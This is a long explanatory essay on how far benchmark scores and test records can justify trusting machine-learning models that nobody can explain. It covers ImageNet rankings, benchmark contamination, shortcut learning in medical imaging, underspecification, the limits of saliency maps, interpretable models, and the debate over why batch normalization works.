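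Moritz Hardt, who took part in most of this research, writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that "benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning." Statisticians had prescribed locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. For decades, the field judged its unexplained methods with a procedure whose own success nobody could explain. The explanations now available indicate where that procedure might become unreliable. A benchmark with two possible answers, a small test set and very varied models is at greater risk than ImageNet was.

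### Rankings and absolute scores

Models' scores fell on the rebuilt ImageNet but their ranking held, though the new pictures closely resembled the old ones. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether the ranking would also hold on a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible. ImageNot also has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each, but its classes are unrelated to ImageNet's. A program collected the pictures from the web by matching their captions to dictionary definitions, and no one checked the labels, so the dataset is full of errors. A network could tell pictures from the two datasets apart with 97% accuracy.

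Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known architectures on ImageNot from scratch. To avoid biasing the results towards the ranking they already knew, they tuned every architecture by the same limited amount. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. Yet the nine ranked in the same order, and the best architecture was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

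Hardt concludes in his essay that rankings are the main benchmark results that carry over to other settings. The evidence for this is good in image classification, with some exceptions. Salaudeen and Hardt mention an earlier study in which rankings did not carry over cleanly to some smaller and older datasets. Two architectures with nearly equal scores can also swap ranks by chance.

Because Salaudeen and Hardt trained every network afresh, their result is about training methods, not trained models. An engineer who had picked the best architecture in 2015 by its ImageNet score would also have picked well for a very different set of pictures, without knowing why that architecture was better. LeCun's side of the alchemy dispute needed this result, because it means that researchers who chose methods by their scores were choosing something more general than skill at one test. But a clinic that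 has to set a threshold for recalling patients must know how often one particular trained model errs on the clinic's scans, and knowing that this model is the best of nine does not help much with that.

Critics of benchmarks often cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. Hardt accepts this objection, along with complaints that benchmarks narrow research, reinforce social biases and depend on badly paid labelling work. The ImageNet results suggest that Goodhart's law operates in more than one way. Competition did little to make researchers fit the particular test images, but it could still have drawn them towards the kind of picture ImageNet contains. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt found that models trained on ImageNet did much worse on a recreation of it that they built from web captions. They attribute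 the difference to ImageNet's creators choosing pictures by looking at them, which favoured stereotypical and overly simple views of each class.

### From a score to a decision

People who quote a benchmark score usually want to claim more than that a model will do well on new examples from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow from validity theory, the branch of psychology concerned with what test results mean. An employer who hires someone based on an intelligence test score relies on a series of reasoning steps beyond the score itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka identify five such steps for benchmarks. Following the psychometrician Michael Kane, they compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, because the whole argument can fail if one step does.

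They use "generalization" to mean the step from the test images to other images from the same source. This step depends on the three statistical conditions. They judge it well supported for ImageNet, though they still have some worry about the reuse of the test set.

Extrapolating from one benchmark to others also requires assuming that performance stays much the same when the pictures, the classes or the scoring rule change. This is false for ImageNet's absolute scores. Salaudeen and Hardt cite ObjectNet, a test set that shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles, on which ordinary ImageNet models scored 40 to 45 points lower. The assumption is roughly true for rankings, so the argument supports only a weaker conclusion, about which models are better.

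Freiesleben and Zezulka use the term conceptualization for the step from results on a set of benchmarks to a claim about the task itself, such as that computers have become better at recognising images. This step depends on whether the benchmarks capture what people mean by the task, which more data cannot settle. Researchers estimate that about a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have several reasonable labels, although the benchmark accepts only one. To compensate, the ImageNet contest counted an answer as correct if the accepted label was among a model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka show how this rule can go wrong. A model gets full marks if it guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, but nothing if it guesses "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" for a picture of the same dog on a street.

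A claim about how predictable something is infers the best possible score from the best score anyone has achieved. This inference needs two more assumptions, that researchers have tried enough kinds of model on enough data, and that the data include the relevant information. Sociologists had to ask whether a low best score meant that the outcome was unpredictable when every entrant did badly in a contest to predict how teenagers' lives turn out. On ImageNet, the inference is complicated by pictures with several reasonable labels. If a photograph shows a dog beside a mailbox and the official answer is "mailbox", a model that answers "dog" has correctly identified an object in the picture, and better image recognition would not tell it which object the labellers had in mind. A plateau a few points below 100% could therefore be a limit of the labels and not of image recognition.

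The last step is the decision to use a model for some purpose. Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the rule for acting on the model's answers reflect the real harms and benefits, treat different groups fairly and have no bad effects on the wider system. ImageNet's classes include the gyromitra, a poisonous mushroom, and the edible hen-of-the-woods. Its metric penalizes mistaking the poisonous one for the edible one no more than the reverse. Someone who builds an app for mushroom pickers therefore cannot use that accuracy figure to decide whether the app is safe, even if every earlier step holds. This is again Rudner's argument, and Freiesleben and Zezulka cite him.

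Most of these assumptions concern the data, the task and the people affected rather than the inside of the model, so a complete account of how the network works would not settle them. For ImageNet, the weak assumption is extrapolation. Knowing what a model relies on could help there, for instance by exposing a shortcut before conditions change.

### What language models changed

Anyone could inspect the training set for ImageNet models, but outsiders do not know what is in the enormous collections of web text used to train language models. A language model's score may therefore reflect questions that were in its training data. That would violate the condition of independence far more directly than any amount of tuning does.

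Researchers call this contamination, and it is difficult to exclude. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews several ways it happens. A developer who searches the training data for exact copies of test questions will miss paraphrases and datasets derived from the benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, in which the developers compared all 1,535 of their training tasks with 3,251 test items from twelve groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check is feasible for a small collection of tasks but much harder when the training data is a large part of the web.

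Contamination can distort rankings as well as scores, since a weaker model may rank higher because it was trained on more data relevant to the test. Hardt proposes training every model a little further on the same task-specific data before the test. This makes the comparison fair even though nobody knows what data the models were trained on earlier.

Benchmarks now also combine many tasks into one ranking, because one language model can attempt almost any task. Hardt compares this to an election in which the tasks are the voters, and elections have well-known paradoxes. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average position over five tasks. Model A beats model B on three tasks and B beats A on two, so A leads with an average position of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Now somebody adds a weak model C, which comes last on the three tasks that A wins but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average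 falls to 1.8 while B's remains 1.6, so B takes the lead even though neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change the order at the top, and that rankings are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes when the tasks are more varied. We therefore can't assume that these newer rankings have the stability that made ImageNet's rankings useful beyond ImageNet.

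The third difficulty is marking the answers. As models overtake the people who used to grade them, researchers increasingly use other models as judges. These judges are biased towards their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a small number of human judgements. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction at most halves the number of human judgements needed, compared with using human judgements alone, and this is also when they are hardest to get.

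### Average scores and consistency

Even a score that meets every statistical condition is an average, so it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Two models can each answer 97% of questions correctly, but one always fails on the same 3%, while the other has a 3% chance of failing on any question each time it is asked. If we ask every question four times and give credit only when all four answers are correct, the first model still scores 97%, but the second scores 0.97⁴, or about 89%. A user can learn which questions the first model gets wrong and avoid them, but can't do this with the second model because it can fail on any question.

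*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models answer 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model counts as consistent only if it answers correctly across the variants and on repeated tries. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged about 86% for consistency, and the weakest of the 18 dropped much further. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with errors on text.

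Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and if the failure would strike people as absurd. Because of this selection, the exam cannot measure how often models fail at simple things in general. It does show that the best models can do these tasks but sometimes fail. With four tries at each question, all five of the best models scored perfectly on the ordinary measure of capability. Someone who plans to let a model run unattended needs the stricter measure, which most benchmarks do not report.

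### The dispute over validity

Researchers who see that a model answers a benchmark's questions and conclude that it "can reason" or "understands the law" are attributing a capability that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call such a capability a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks, finds widespread gaps in construct validity, and offers eight recommendations and a checklist for people who design or interpret benchmarks. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tells reviewers to ask what a study's benchmark is meant to measure and why the study uses it, and warns that wide use does not make a benchmark valid.

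Benchmarks usually have enough questions to measure a model's score precisely. MMLU, for example, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, enough to estimate a score of 90% to within half a point. But that precision applies only to questions like those in MMLU. It doesn't help us tell whether the model has a graduate's knowledge or is only good at multiple-choice questions.

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe two standard ways a test can mismeasure its construct. It may leave out part of what the construct involves, as a test of legal reasoning would if it never required an argument. Or it may reward something irrelevant, as a mathematics test with long, wordy questions partly rewards reading skill. Psychologists have spent decades developing theories of how human abilities relate to one another, and they use these theories to check their tests. Nobody has a comparable theory for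 language models, and a test that works for people may measure something different in a model. Testing was supposed to make up for the lack of such a theory. It can do so for estimates of a model's future errors on similar questions, but apparently not for claims about its general abilities.

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of this. Even Freiesleben and Zezulka think tests of general capability are worth having, because users want models for thousands of different purposes and nobody can build a benchmark for each. Hardt replies that critics have long been right about benchmarks, yet benchmarks have kept producing better models. He argues that anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real must accept that benchmarks have worked in some sense. This record is strong evidence for using benchmarks to choose between methods, the use he mainly defends. It is weaker evidence for the newer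 practice of inferring a model's abilities from its score, since the record comes largely from the ImageNet era and Hardt himself says the field got by "mostly by sheer luck".

Hardt wants a science of benchmarks so that their success depends less on luck, and research has already shown that some appealing fixes fail. One proposal was to have people keep adding questions that the current best model gets wrong, so that the test would get harder as models improved. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof by Hardt's group that progress under this scheme can stall after a few rounds.

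## Whether a record of reliability can replace an explanation

Most people who use a model they cannot explain do so because it has usually been right. Vallor and Wu (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue that such people have implicitly adopted reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to give true results, even if the believer does not know how the process works. Someone with good eyesight is justified in believing there is a tree outside without knowing any optics, and a reliabilist can say the same of a doctor who believes a well-tested network.

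The argument for accepting unexplained models on these grounds is short:

1. If a process reliably gives true results, people are justified in believing its results.
2. Testing can establish that a model reliably gives true results.
3. People can therefore be justified in believing a model's results without an explanation of how it works.

Most of the serious objections are to the claim about testing, because a model can pass a demanding test for reasons that do not hold outside it.

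### Reliabilism for computers

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave reliabilism its modern form in 1979. One of his illustrations is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck and gives no reason to expect another.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. They argue that researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results even if, as Humphreys thought, no person can examine every step, because they can find evidence of reliability outside the computation. Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly, validate its results against measurements, and build several different models to see whether they agree. They can also consult the history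 of similar programs and the judgement of experts, although Durán and Formanek regard expert judgement alone as rather weak evidence.

Goldman required only that a process be reliable, not that people know it is. Durán and Formanek also require reasons for trusting the checks on its reliability, since scientists would otherwise have no motive for making the checks. A clinic needs this stricter version because it has to choose a model before it knows which ones are reliable. But reasons for trusting a check may rest on further checks, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain ends.

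In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the view to machine learning and denies that accuracy is enough for reliability. His main example is a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs and reported an AUC of 0.954. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This is good evidence that the original network had not just memorised the photographs, but it does not rule out that the two groups of photographs differed in some way unrelated to crime.

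Durán holds that nobody is justified in believing that a man is a criminal because this network classified him as one. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network has no connection with research on either. Durán therefore asks for three kinds of evidence: good technical performance, a basis in established science and expertise, and scrutiny by the scientific community. For example, researchers used the system BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that the drug could expose some patients to other viruses, and the debate helped settle when doctors could rely on the suggestion.

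These requirements make it more plausible that a reliable process justifies belief, but they also mean that a record of correct answers is no longer enough. Experts reject the face classifier because of what they know about crime, which is a kind of explanation of crime, though not of the network. Grote, Genin and Sullivan argue in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that Durán's approach works best where experts already agree on how to use and judge a model, but that opaque models tend to undermine such agreement. Judges, for instance, disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of risk.

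Humphreys came to favour a form of reliabilism, but he did not think counting correct results was enough. A face-recognition program might identify thousands of suspects correctly and then place an innocent person at the scene of a crime. That one mistake would hardly change the program's record, but Humphreys thought it could be serious enough for investigators to stop calling the program reliable. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such errors occur when an indicator of reliability is missing, incorrect or inadequate, so investigators can revise their judgement on that basis, whatever the program's record. This reply preserves the theory, but it does less to protect innocent suspects unless somebody notices the problem with the indicator beforehand.

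Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, defends opaque models by arguing that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as a justified belief or an assurance that the model does not discriminate, and that there may be other ways to get it. A bank can compare its model's decisions across groups of applicants and correct a disparity without knowing how the model works. Krishnan thinks that people who treat opacity as the problem have confused one possible solution, interpretability, with the problem itself. This seems right for any fault the bank already has in mind, but it is less clear how the bank would find a disparity between groups it had never thought to compare.

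### Whether people are any more transparent

People often cannot explain their own judgments either. A radiologist who spots a tumour cannot describe how her visual system did it, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not match what happened in her brain. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) conclude that many critics hold machines to a double standard. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human decision-makers do not meet this standard. They quote a researcher's remark that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed applicant than for a dishevelled one. The checker would be unlikely to give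 grooming as the reason.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanation, but they want the kind of explanation people give each other. If Mary stays home on Saturday night because she is saving for a house, that explains her decision, and we don't need to know what her neurons were doing. They think a model's users should likewise ask for the main reasons behind a decision, not for details of how the model works internally.

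Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that models may be as transparent as people but denies that this settles the matter, because the hidden processes in people are stable, similar from one person to the next, and familiar from long experience. Models differ widely in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. Hill's main example, that an AI system might carry out its instructions in a catastrophic way, is a contested prediction, but his reasoning also applies to ordinary cases. A hospital that hires a radiologist from another city need not check whether she has been diagnosing pneumonia from the typeface on the X-rays, because her new colleagues know roughly how radiologists go wrong, for instance when they are tired or when a disease is rare. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency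 for algorithms in certain situations.

The double-standard argument is therefore a good answer to anyone who demands a full account of how a model works because people can fully explain their own reasoning. It is a weaker defence of relying on test records, because even if a radiologist and a network have both read 10,000 scans with the same accuracy, the hospital knows much more about what the radiologist will do with an unusual scan.

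### How a useless rule can pass a test

The typeface example is less fanciful than it sounds. Networks often learn shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the test data but have no stable connection with the task. Suppose that two hospitals have 1,000 patients each. The first takes the sickest people in the region, and 30% of its patients have pneumonia, compared with 2% at the second. Together they have 320 patients with pneumonia and 1,680 without. Now take a rule that ignores the lungs completely and flags everyone from the first hospital. The share of cases it catches and the share of healthy patients it correctly clears are

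$$\frac{300}{320} \approx 94\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{980}{1{,}680} \approx 58\%.$$

The rule's AUC is about 0.76, which could be mistaken for modest diagnostic skill. At a third hospital, the rule is useless because it will flag either nobody or everybody, depending on how it treats unfamiliar scans.

The rule will do about as well on held-out patients from the same two hospitals, so holding data out does not reveal the problem. The held-out score meets all the statistical conditions and correctly estimates how well the rule will do on this mixture of patients. Developers would see the fault if they scored each hospital separately, because the rule treats every patient within a hospital alike, but they would first have to suspect that the hospital mattered.

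Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found much the same thing in real X-rays. They collected 158,323 chest images from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others. For the Mount Sinai and National Institutes images, predicting pneumonia from the source alone gave an AUC of 0.861, and networks could identify which of the two sources an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. A network trained on both collections to detect pneumonia reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on the images from Indiana.

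Zech and colleagues then tested whether the unequal rates of pneumonia were to blame. When they resampled the data so that both sources had the same rate, the resulting network did about as well in Indiana as on data from those sources. When they gave one source ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher on data from those sources but not in Indiana, so the imbalance had raised its score without improving its ability to detect pneumonia.

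A purer case comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers in a hurry often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. A network could then succeed by recognising the collection. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that such networks relied on features like text markers and the position of the patient. The networks appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a network relying on a shortcut may pass a test in a new hospital. For example, if hospitals everywhere use portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, a network that recognises portable machines will seem to recognise severe illness, and will fail only when a hospital changes that routine.

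### The asthma rule

A case from the 1990s is harder for defenders of testing to answer, because the pattern in the data was real and would probably have held in other hospitals. According to Caruana and colleagues (2015), researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network gave the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for a simple statistical model. But another team had trained a program to produce readable rules from the same data, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

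The network's prediction that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die was true of the patients in the data. Doctors knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for people with asthma, so they often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below average. If a hospital had used the prediction to send asthmatic patients home, it would have removed the treatment that made the prediction true. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they decided not to use it on patients because they worried that it had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

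More records from more hospitals would have confirmed the asthma rule, as long as doctors there also gave asthmatic patients urgent care. A trial in which the network decided who went home would have exposed the error, but only by endangering patients. The researchers avoided this because they could read the rule and doctors knew enough about asthma to see what was wrong with it. Durán can count this as a success for his broader version of reliabilism, which includes expert scrutiny. But the experts could scrutinise the pattern only because a second program had made it visible.

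### Equal scores, different models

A test score can also fail to show which of several possible models the developers have. If every patient with pneumonia in an evaluation set has a shadow on the lung and a ward label in the corner of the image, and no healthy patient has either, a network that relies on the shadow and one that relies on the label will both get a perfect score. Training may produce either network, and the score gives the developers no reason to think they have the one that relies on the shadow.

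In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification and showed that it arises in ordinary training. They trained groups of networks with the same data, architecture and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. The networks in each group scored almost identically on held-out data. Their performance differed much more on stress tests, such as recognising pixelated photographs or diagnosing eye disease from images taken with a type of camera absent from the training data. A hospital could therefore retrain its model on the same data, see no change in the held-out score, and get a model that performs worse than the old one on images from a new type of camera.

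Underspecification weakens the comparison with the espresso machine. The owner learns more about the machine by drinking more of its coffee, but more test cases of the same kind may never distinguish two networks that differ only on unfamiliar cases.

The networks in these studies are small by current standards, but evidence from 2025 suggests that larger models and datasets have not solved the problem. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why so few AI systems for COVID-19 imaging were fit for clinical use. It adds that the problem affects other diseases and many architectures, and that more data does not necessarily help. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu and colleagues at Microsoft stress-tested six leading general-purpose models on medical benchmarks. The models often answered questions about an image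 correctly even after the researchers had removed it, so they must have been getting the answers some other way. Neither result shows how often current models would harm patients, but both suggest that shortcuts are not limited to one generation of networks.

### Looking for faults from outside and inside

Defenders of testing can reasonably reply that better tests exposed most of these faults. Zech and colleagues used a third group of hospitals and D'Amour and colleagues unusual images, and neither team had to work out what the networks' parameters meant.

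Researchers can test for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each respond to one suspicious property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate a dataset's COVID-19 images from the rest, a diagnostic network could rely on the same property as a shortcut. The networks detected shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated.

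However, a detective for sharpness finds only differences in sharpness, so somebody still has to think of the property to check. Ratti considers shortcuts hard to anticipate because the features a network uses often do not match any human concept. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) describes a case that few people would have thought to test, in which Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed the car down on the highway.

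Looking inside the model might solve this problem, since the investigator would not have to guess in advance what the model uses. DeGrave and colleagues relied on post-hoc explanations, which come from separate techniques applied after the model has given its answer. One common type, the saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. Another technique, LIME, makes many small changes to an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. If a network predicts flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. In a well-known demonstration, researchers used LIME to show that a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

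But these explanations can be wrong. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested several kinds of saliency map by replacing a network's trained parameters with random numbers. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map of that learning should change completely. Some of the maps hardly changed, because they had been highlighting the outlines of objects, which look convincing to a person whether or not the network uses them.

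*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi et al., 2021) points out that even an accurate map can mislead. A bright patch on a lung shows where the network was sensitive but not what it was sensitive to, and a doctor who sees a patch over an area of fluid will naturally assume that the network responded to the fluid. The paper concludes that hospitals should rely on thorough validation rather than on such explanations when deciding whether to trust a model's output for an individual patient.

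Grote and colleagues add that the leading techniques for explaining models often disagree with one another and that people can manipulate them. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest company could produce explanations that make an unfair model look fair. A hospital that accepts a model because of its explanations therefore needs to know whether those explanations are reliable, and it would presumably have to test them to find out.

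This is a strong objection to using post-hoc explanations instead of tests, but a weaker one to using them to decide what to test. If a saliency map highlights the text in the corner of an X-ray, a researcher can cover the text and see whether the model's diagnosis changes. The map may be wrong nine times out of ten and still be useful, because the result of the test does not depend on the map being right.

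### Models that people can read

Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, argues that for many important decisions people can use a model simple enough to understand, so they don't have to choose between an opaque model and a doubtful explanation of it. A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to an opaque model, because it would then do everything the model does and make the model unnecessary. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

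Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Her group's alternative predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from one Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check whether the court has his age and record right, and a critic can question whether the court should consider sex.

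Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is strongest for structured data, such as a table of ages, test results and previous convictions, in which each column already means something to people. The asthma case also supports her. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to pneumonia data with a model that adds up a separate curve for each risk factor, along with some interactions between pairs of factors. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried, and doctors could see the misleading curve for asthma and correct it. Buijsman cites four more recent studies that looked for a clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy and found none.

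On the other side, Agarwal proves in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, within a formal framework, that any simple classifier can be replaced by a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. The theorem does not guarantee that the improvement will be large or that developers can find the better classifier with the data they have. Readable rules are harder to produce for images, sound and text, because they need features that people can name, while networks build their own features.

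Rudin's argument therefore mainly shifts the burden of proof. A court or hospital that wants to use an opaque model on tabular data should first have to show that a readable one does worse. Where no readable model performs nearly as well, people still have to decide how much to trust the opaque model's record.

### Where a good record stops counting

Reliabilists have long had to specify which process they are calling reliable, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. The rule that flags everyone from the first hospital is fairly accurate if the process is "diagnosing patients from these two hospitals" and worthless if it is "diagnosing patients", though its record is the same under both descriptions. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. By his account, it did well in the United States,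 but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations agreed with those of local doctors.

Buijsman has proposed a more precise answer, which Grote and colleagues summarise. A process has to be right across a range of cases similar to the one at hand, and the range has to be wide enough to rule out accidental success. But cases can be similar in many ways. A doctor would consider two patients with the same shadow on the lung alike even if they were in different hospitals, while the rule in the example treats them as opposites. To predict a model's errors, people need to know which similarities affect the model, and they don't know this when the model is opaque.

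Whether a reliable model leads to good decisions also depends on the people who use it. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it threatens a model's performance on new patients or the quality of the decisions clinicians make with its help. Buijsman describes several experiments on decisions made with a model's help. In one, Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews with the help of a system that was right 86% of the time. Participants were right 55.5% of the time without the system and 53.9% of the time with it, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse and put in less effort than those whose system was 75% accurate.

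A reliabilist can respond by testing the person and the model together, which seems right as far as it goes. Buijsman himself does not think current explanations are good enough to fix the problem, and would rather give opaque models a supporting role in which a person can still explain the final decision. A joint test, however, adds to what must stay the same for its result to hold. If the staff grow used to the model and stop checking it, the old result no longer applies, even though neither the model nor the patients have changed.

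Testing therefore justifies relying on an unexplained model in conditions like those of the test. The remaining disagreement is about how to find out where those conditions end. Durán would ask experts and the wider scientific community, D'Amour and colleagues would use more varied stress tests, and Rudin would build a model that people can read to find its limits.

Engineers can miss a program's limits even when they can read its code. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because of navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Durán describes how the software tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The new rocket's flight path produced a larger number. The software's excellent record did not reveal this problem, and the engineers had not adequately checked the old code against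 the new flight path. If they had, they would have known before the launch exactly where the record would stop being a guide. Nobody can yet find such a limit by reading the parameters of a large neural network.

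## What explanation has added to machine learning research

Hospitals want a model explained so that they know when to trust it, while researchers who design training methods want explanations to help them decide what to try next. If researchers can find good methods without explanations, as LeCun argued against Rahimi, the lack of theory does the field little harm. But if they often misjudge why a method worked, they will build on the wrong part of it, and some of the progress in their scores will not be real.

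### How researchers find and test improvements

A typical advance starts from a baseline, an existing method with a known score. A researcher proposes a change, trains a network with it, and keeps the change if the score rises. Most new methods change several things at once, so a careful researcher then runs an ablation study, removing one part at a time and retraining.

Suppose a baseline scores 90.0 and a new method scores 93.0. The new method adds an unusual layer, trains for twice as long and uses a better learning rate. It scores 91.3 without the longer training, 91.8 without the better learning rate, and 92.9 without the new layer. The layer therefore adds only 0.1 points, but the researcher will probably present it as the paper's main contribution.

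Ablation can mislead when two parts do the same job, because removing either one alone changes nothing. It also shows which parts matter but not why. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) trained an image-recognition network with and without batch normalization, which Rahimi had complained nobody could properly explain. The network scored 83% with it and 80% without it. That result fits any explanation of why batch normalization helps, including the one most researchers believed at the time, which was probably wrong.

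### Batch normalization and its first explanation

Networks usually train on small random batches of examples, and each neuron produces one number per example. Batch normalization takes the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on that a neuron produces for one batch and adjusts them in two steps:

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma \hat{x}_i + \beta$$

The first step subtracts the batch's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation, with a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero. If the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and the variance σ² are both 5, and the normalized values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The second step multiplies these values by γ and adds β, which the network learns along with its other parameters. If it learned γ = √5 and β = 5, it would get the original numbers back, so the normalization does not restrict what the network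 can compute. After training, the network uses a fixed mean and variance instead of the batch's, so its output for one picture does not depend on the other pictures in the batch.

In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) based their method on a theory. Each layer's inputs change whenever the parameters of earlier layers change, so the layer must keep adjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift. They thought it slowed training and expected that fixing the mean and variance of the inputs would reduce it. When they added batch normalization to a leading ImageNet network, the network reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

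Other researchers adopted the explanation together with the method. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying the problem of internal covariate shift and offers a different solution.

Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation by reintroducing the shift. After each batch normalization layer, they added random noise whose mean and variance changed at every training step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without batch normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalized one and much better than the network without batch normalization, which should not have happened if stability were the reason the method worked. Adding the same amount of noise to the network without batch normalization stopped it from training entirely.

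Because the mean and variance may have been the wrong things to measure, Santurkar and colleagues also compared each layer's gradient before and after the earlier layers had updated. The difference shows how much those updates alter the way the layer's own weights should change. By this measure, networks with batch normalization had as much internal covariate shift as networks without it, and sometimes more.

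Santurkar and colleagues' own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother. The gradient gives the best direction only at the network's current position. On a jagged surface it may point in a quite different direction a short distance away, so training has to take small steps. They measured how much the gradient changed along the direction of each step and found that it changed nearly a hundred times less with batch normalization, especially early in training. They also proved, under fairly mild conditions, that adding one such layer makes the loss less steep with respect to that layer's outputs. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) adds some support. In its small experiment, networks with batch normalization were much harder to fit to a loss surface with an irregular, random pattern.

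The new explanation suggested that other ways of smoothing the surface should work too. Santurkar and colleagues tried three other forms of normalization, which do not keep the layers' inputs stable, and all three improved training by about as much. The first explanation gave no reason to expect this. The evidence comes from fairly small networks, though, and is mainly about the speed of training. Santurkar and colleagues only conjecture about why batch normalization also improves accuracy on new examples.

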